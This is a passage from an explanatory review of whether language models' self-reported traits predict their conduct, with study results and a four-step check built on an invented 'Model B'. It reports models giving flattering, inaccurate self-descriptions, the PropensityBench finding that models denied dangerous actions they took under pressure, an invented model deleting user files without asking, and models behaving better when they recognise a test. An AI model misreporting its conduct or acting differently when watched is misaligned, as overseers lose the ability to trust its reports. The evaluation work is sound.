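How well a self-description predicts conduct also depends on the kind of conduct. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured which entities five leading models preferred, then looked for signs of those preferences in the models' work. All five gave donation advice that matched their preferences, and refused more often when a user asked for a recommendation involving an entity they liked less. But the study found no consistent effect on how accurately the models answered questions, and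 no sign of one in complex tasks with several steps. Advice is close to a statement of preference, so it is the easiest kind of conduct to predict from a stated preference.

Advice and action can also differ within one model. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,200 scenarios covering 20 behaviours, including financial, ethical, health, recreational and social risk-taking. Depending on the scenario, the model said what it would do itself, advised a user on daily life, advised a user on a task, or carried out the task. Each model behaved consistently within any one setting, but its pattern across the 20 behaviours was less similar between settings. The average correlation was 0.89 between the two kinds of advice and 0.63 between first-person choices and tasks.

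Liu and colleagues also found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behaviour. This figure is hard to interpret because it compares an agreement score with the share of scenarios in which the model chose one option over the other. Even if a model describes itself accurately, an agreement score of 70 per cent need not correspond to choosing that option in 70 per cent of scenarios.

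### How much of the gap a difference in meaning could explain

If each model described itself accurately but had its own idea of "cautious", self-ratings would match other people's ratings less well. An invented extreme case shows how much less. Suppose caution consists of k unrelated kinds of conduct, all equally common. People count all of them equally, while each model counts only one, which varies from model to model, and reports it perfectly. The correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings would then be

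r = 1/√k

With four kinds of conduct, the correlation would be 0.5. The noise in Contreras's human ratings would reduce this by about a third, to 0.33, which is well above the top of the observed interval, 0.18. To get down to 0.18, the word would have to refer, for each model, to only one of about 13 unrelated kinds of conduct. Real models have more of a word's meaning in common than that, and the kinds of conduct it covers are usually somewhat correlated. Both would raise the correlation, so differences in meaning alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The calculation assumes that the raters saw every kind of conduct the models' self-descriptions referred to, but twenty chat requests may not have covered them all.

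Two predictions allow a more direct test. If differences in meaning were the main problem, a model's self-ratings should track changes in its own behaviour better than they track differences between models, because a single model presumably uses the word in the same sense each time. Self-ratings should also match behaviour more closely when the questions are specific, because specific questions leave less to interpret.

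The results of Kocielnik, Han and colleagues initially seem to support the first prediction. The researchers separated changes within each model from differences between models' averages, and expressed both as standardised coefficients, which can be read roughly like correlations.

| Self-report and task, same conversation | Changes within a model | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|
| Intention, cards | 0.30 | 0.24 |
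| Intention, changing an answer under pressure | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Attitude, confidence in facts | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Intention to be unbiased, stereotypes | −0.63 | −0.03 |
| Big Five neuroticism, cards | At most 0.05 | 0.63 |

The first three rows fit the prediction, but they come from the same-conversation tests, in which a model can read its own answers before it acts. In separate conversations, the link within models disappeared for social pressure and remained strong only for confidence in facts. A fixed meaning also can't explain why the relationship for stereotypes is negative. The Big Five result is the reverse of the prediction. Models that rated themselves as more neurotic turned over fewer cards on average, but changes in one model's self-rating did not predict changes in its play.

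Blandfort and Pawar's test is stricter because they calculated each correlation within a single model, so differences between models in what a word means or how they use the scale can't lower it. The correlation for a direct estimate was still only 0.04.

Attempts to change a model also provide evidence against the first prediction. In *The Personality Illusion*, prompting models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had almost no effect on how readily they gave in to a user's opinion. Kocielnik and colleagues found the same gap between self-ratings and behaviour in their steering experiments on risk. The fine-tuning results are more favourable, because some models trained on risky choices or harmful answers described themselves accordingly. Self-ratings therefore reflect some changes within a model, but not reliably enough to support the idea that the model accurately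 reports a private definition.

The evidence supports the second prediction somewhat better. Specific questions predicted behaviour better than the Big Five did, and showing models the exact test questions raised the correlation between their self-estimates and their behaviour from 0.04 to 0.24. However, their estimates for AI agents in general then predicted their behaviour just as well, so the improvement probably came from information about the situation rather than self-knowledge. Contreras's items already described observable habits and mostly avoided trait words, yet four of the five traits still showed almost no relationship with people's ratings. Models can disagree about what counts as "extensive hedging", but the phrase leaves much less room for interpretation than a bare word like "cautious".

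Mahajan and colleagues provide the best evidence of a problem with wording. A question such as "Truthfulness or privacy?" has no single answer without a context, and much of the gap disappeared when they left out the comparisons that models called undecided. This suggests that abstract words are often too vague for a model to answer meaningfully, but it doesn't show that different models fill in the missing context differently.

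Self-presentation fits some findings that a difference in meaning doesn't explain, such as that models expect less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general. On PropensityBench, an evaluation of dangerous actions under pressure, models asked directly for estimates of their own behaviour almost always denied that they would misbehave, and their answers had no correlation with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.21 when they only had to say in which of two situations they would be more likely to misbehave, which they could answer without admitting to a high rate of misbehaviour.

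But self-presentation can't be the whole explanation either. If it made every model sound equally careful, it would change their scores but not their order, so it would have to affect some models more than others to produce Contreras's results. This is possible, since one developer may reward sounding careful and another may reward sounding willing to help, which might be why Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself so low on guardedness. Some self-descriptions are also unflattering. The largest gap Liu and colleagues found was for acting rashly when upset, which the models often described themselves as more prone to than their choices justified. Flattering self-presentation can't explain that gap, though a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items could.

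Asking models about AI agents in general removes most of the flattery from their answers, but the answers still predict conduct only modestly. If models knew their own tendencies in detail and were hiding them, their answers about themselves should still rank situations better than other models' answers do. They don't, so poor self-knowledge probably contributes more to the gap between self-description and conduct than either differences in meaning or self-presentation. Poor self-knowledge may matter less for behaviour that is stable across conversations, such as how models handle confidence in facts.

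Model A's 67 and Model B's 37 could still come from different meanings of "risk tolerance", and the sources of error described here would make such a difference harder to detect.

### How to check a self-description

Suppose Model B, from the opening example, writes, "I'm a cautious assistant. I'd put my risk tolerance at about 37 out of 100." A reader who wants to know what to expect from it can take four steps. The example and all its results are invented.

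The first is to ask **what the model would do in specific situations**. For example, if a user wants to free up disk space and one folder may hold the only copy of her photos, would the model delete it or ask her first? Model B says it would ask in 19 of 20 situations like this. But in 20 investment questions where the riskier option has the higher average return, it recommends that option 15 times, so its caution apparently doesn't extend to money.

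Naming the situation removes much of the vagueness of "cautious". But it doesn't give the model better access to its own tendencies, and what the model says it would do may not match what it does in the task, as Liu and colleagues found. Each question should go in a new conversation, separate from any test of behaviour, so that the model's answers don't influence its actions. Asking the same questions about capable AI agents in general is also useful. If the answers are the same, Model B may just be describing a typical assistant. If the answers about agents in general are much less flattering, self-presentation is a likely reason.

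Another way to limit flattering self-descriptions is to have the model choose between two statements that sound equally good, such as "I check a user's figures before relying on them" and "I suggest approaches the user hasn't considered". Okada and colleagues built 30 such pairs for the Big Five and tested them on nine models, which played 50 invented people with known personalities. On ordinary rating scales, an instruction to make a good impression moved the models' scores a long way towards the approved answers. With matched pairs, the scores moved much less and still largely reflected the assigned personalities. However, the models could read those personalities in the prompt. Matched pairs can make it harder for a model to give the approved answer every time, but they can't give it information about how it actually behaves.

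The second step is to have Model B rate fixed vignettes of other AI agents for risk tolerance. It gives 85 to an agent that deletes files without asking and 35 to one that recommends gambles with good odds, so it seems to use "risk tolerance" mainly to mean a readiness to act without permission. Vignette ratings can show what the term covers and how the model uses the scale, but not whether the model applies the same standard to itself or whether its self-description is true.

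The third is to **compare the model with its own earlier version** before comparing it with other models. Two versions from one developer are more likely than models from two developers to give the trait word the same meaning and use the scale in the same way. New versions can still be much stricter or more lenient raters, so both should rate the same vignettes. The previous version of Model B gave itself 52, and the two versions' vignette ratings are nearly identical. The drop from 52 to 37 is therefore probably a real change in how the model describes itself, but its behaviour may not have changed with it. When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained misaligned models on correct answers, the models' self-ratings improved much more than their behaviour.

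The last step is to **check the self-description against observed conduct**. In 200 test tasks, Model B deleted files without asking 48 times, or 24 per cent, although it had said it would do so in only one situation out of 20. The earlier version did so 50 times. The margin of error on the difference between the versions is about 8 percentage points, so there is no sign that the new version is more careful. Only this step can correct for both self-presentation and a model's poor access to its own tendencies. However, the results apply only to conduct like that in the test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

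The original statement can now become something more useful:

Model B calls itself cautious, mainly meaning that it asks before acting. It readily recommends gambles with good odds. It says it would almost always ask before deleting a user's files, but it deleted them without asking in 24 per cent of test tasks. The previous version deleted files without asking about as often, although it rated its own risk tolerance 15 points higher.

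For a reader who can't run such tests, published results for similar models are a better starting point than Model B's description of itself. In the study by Blandfort and Pawar, other models' measured behaviour predicted a model's behaviour better than anything the model said about itself. Published results are least useful where models differ most, as in some evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies. In those evaluations, the average behaviour of other models was sometimes no help in predicting how a given model would behave.

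### Tables that rank models by self-reported traits

Contreras's correlations give an idea of how far to trust a table that ranks models by how cautious or bold they say they are. If the scores have the usual bell-shaped distribution, the chance that self-ratings put two models in the same order as people's ratings do is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

At the average correlation of 0.09, self-descriptions would put two models in the same order on a trait as their conduct does 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The figure is 63 per cent for verbosity and about 46 per cent for guardedness. For comparison, model judges would put two models in the same order of guardedness as people do 72 per cent of the time.

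Kocielnik, Han and colleagues are more optimistic, suggesting that self-reports could help people choose between models because some differences between models' average scores matched differences in behaviour, as with neuroticism and the card game. This may work for a particular trait and task, but their comparison covers only 11 models and eight trait-task pairings, and one of the strongest relationships, between openness and stereotypes, was in the wrong direction. Anyone using a self-report score this way would first have to confirm that it predicts the relevant behaviour in a new set of models.

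Consistent scores or choices are not enough to show how a model will behave. Contreras's questionnaire gave nearly the same results every time, but a preference for one end of the scale can be just as stable. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives (2026)*, rankings fitted to seven models' choices predicted their other choices of the same kind with 94 per cent accuracy, but the study still reports a gap between these preferences and behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models (2026)* found that models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in one-off questions than in strategic games.

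A table based on conduct is still better, provided its title names the conduct measured. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models (2026)* estimates risk aversion from models' choices and finds that every model tested is risk-averse, to a degree that varies between developers. Yet several of the models Mikaelson and colleagues tested were almost exactly risk-neutral in coin tosses for tokens. The column heading "risk aversion in these choices" would be accurate for either study, but "risk tolerance" would encourage readers to expect the same caution with medicines or files.

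If a table includes self-ratings, it should give the exact question and model version, and show measured conduct in the next column so that readers can see where the two disagree. If a model ranks as the most cautious by self-rating but among the least cautious in tests, readers would want to examine it before giving it access to anything important.
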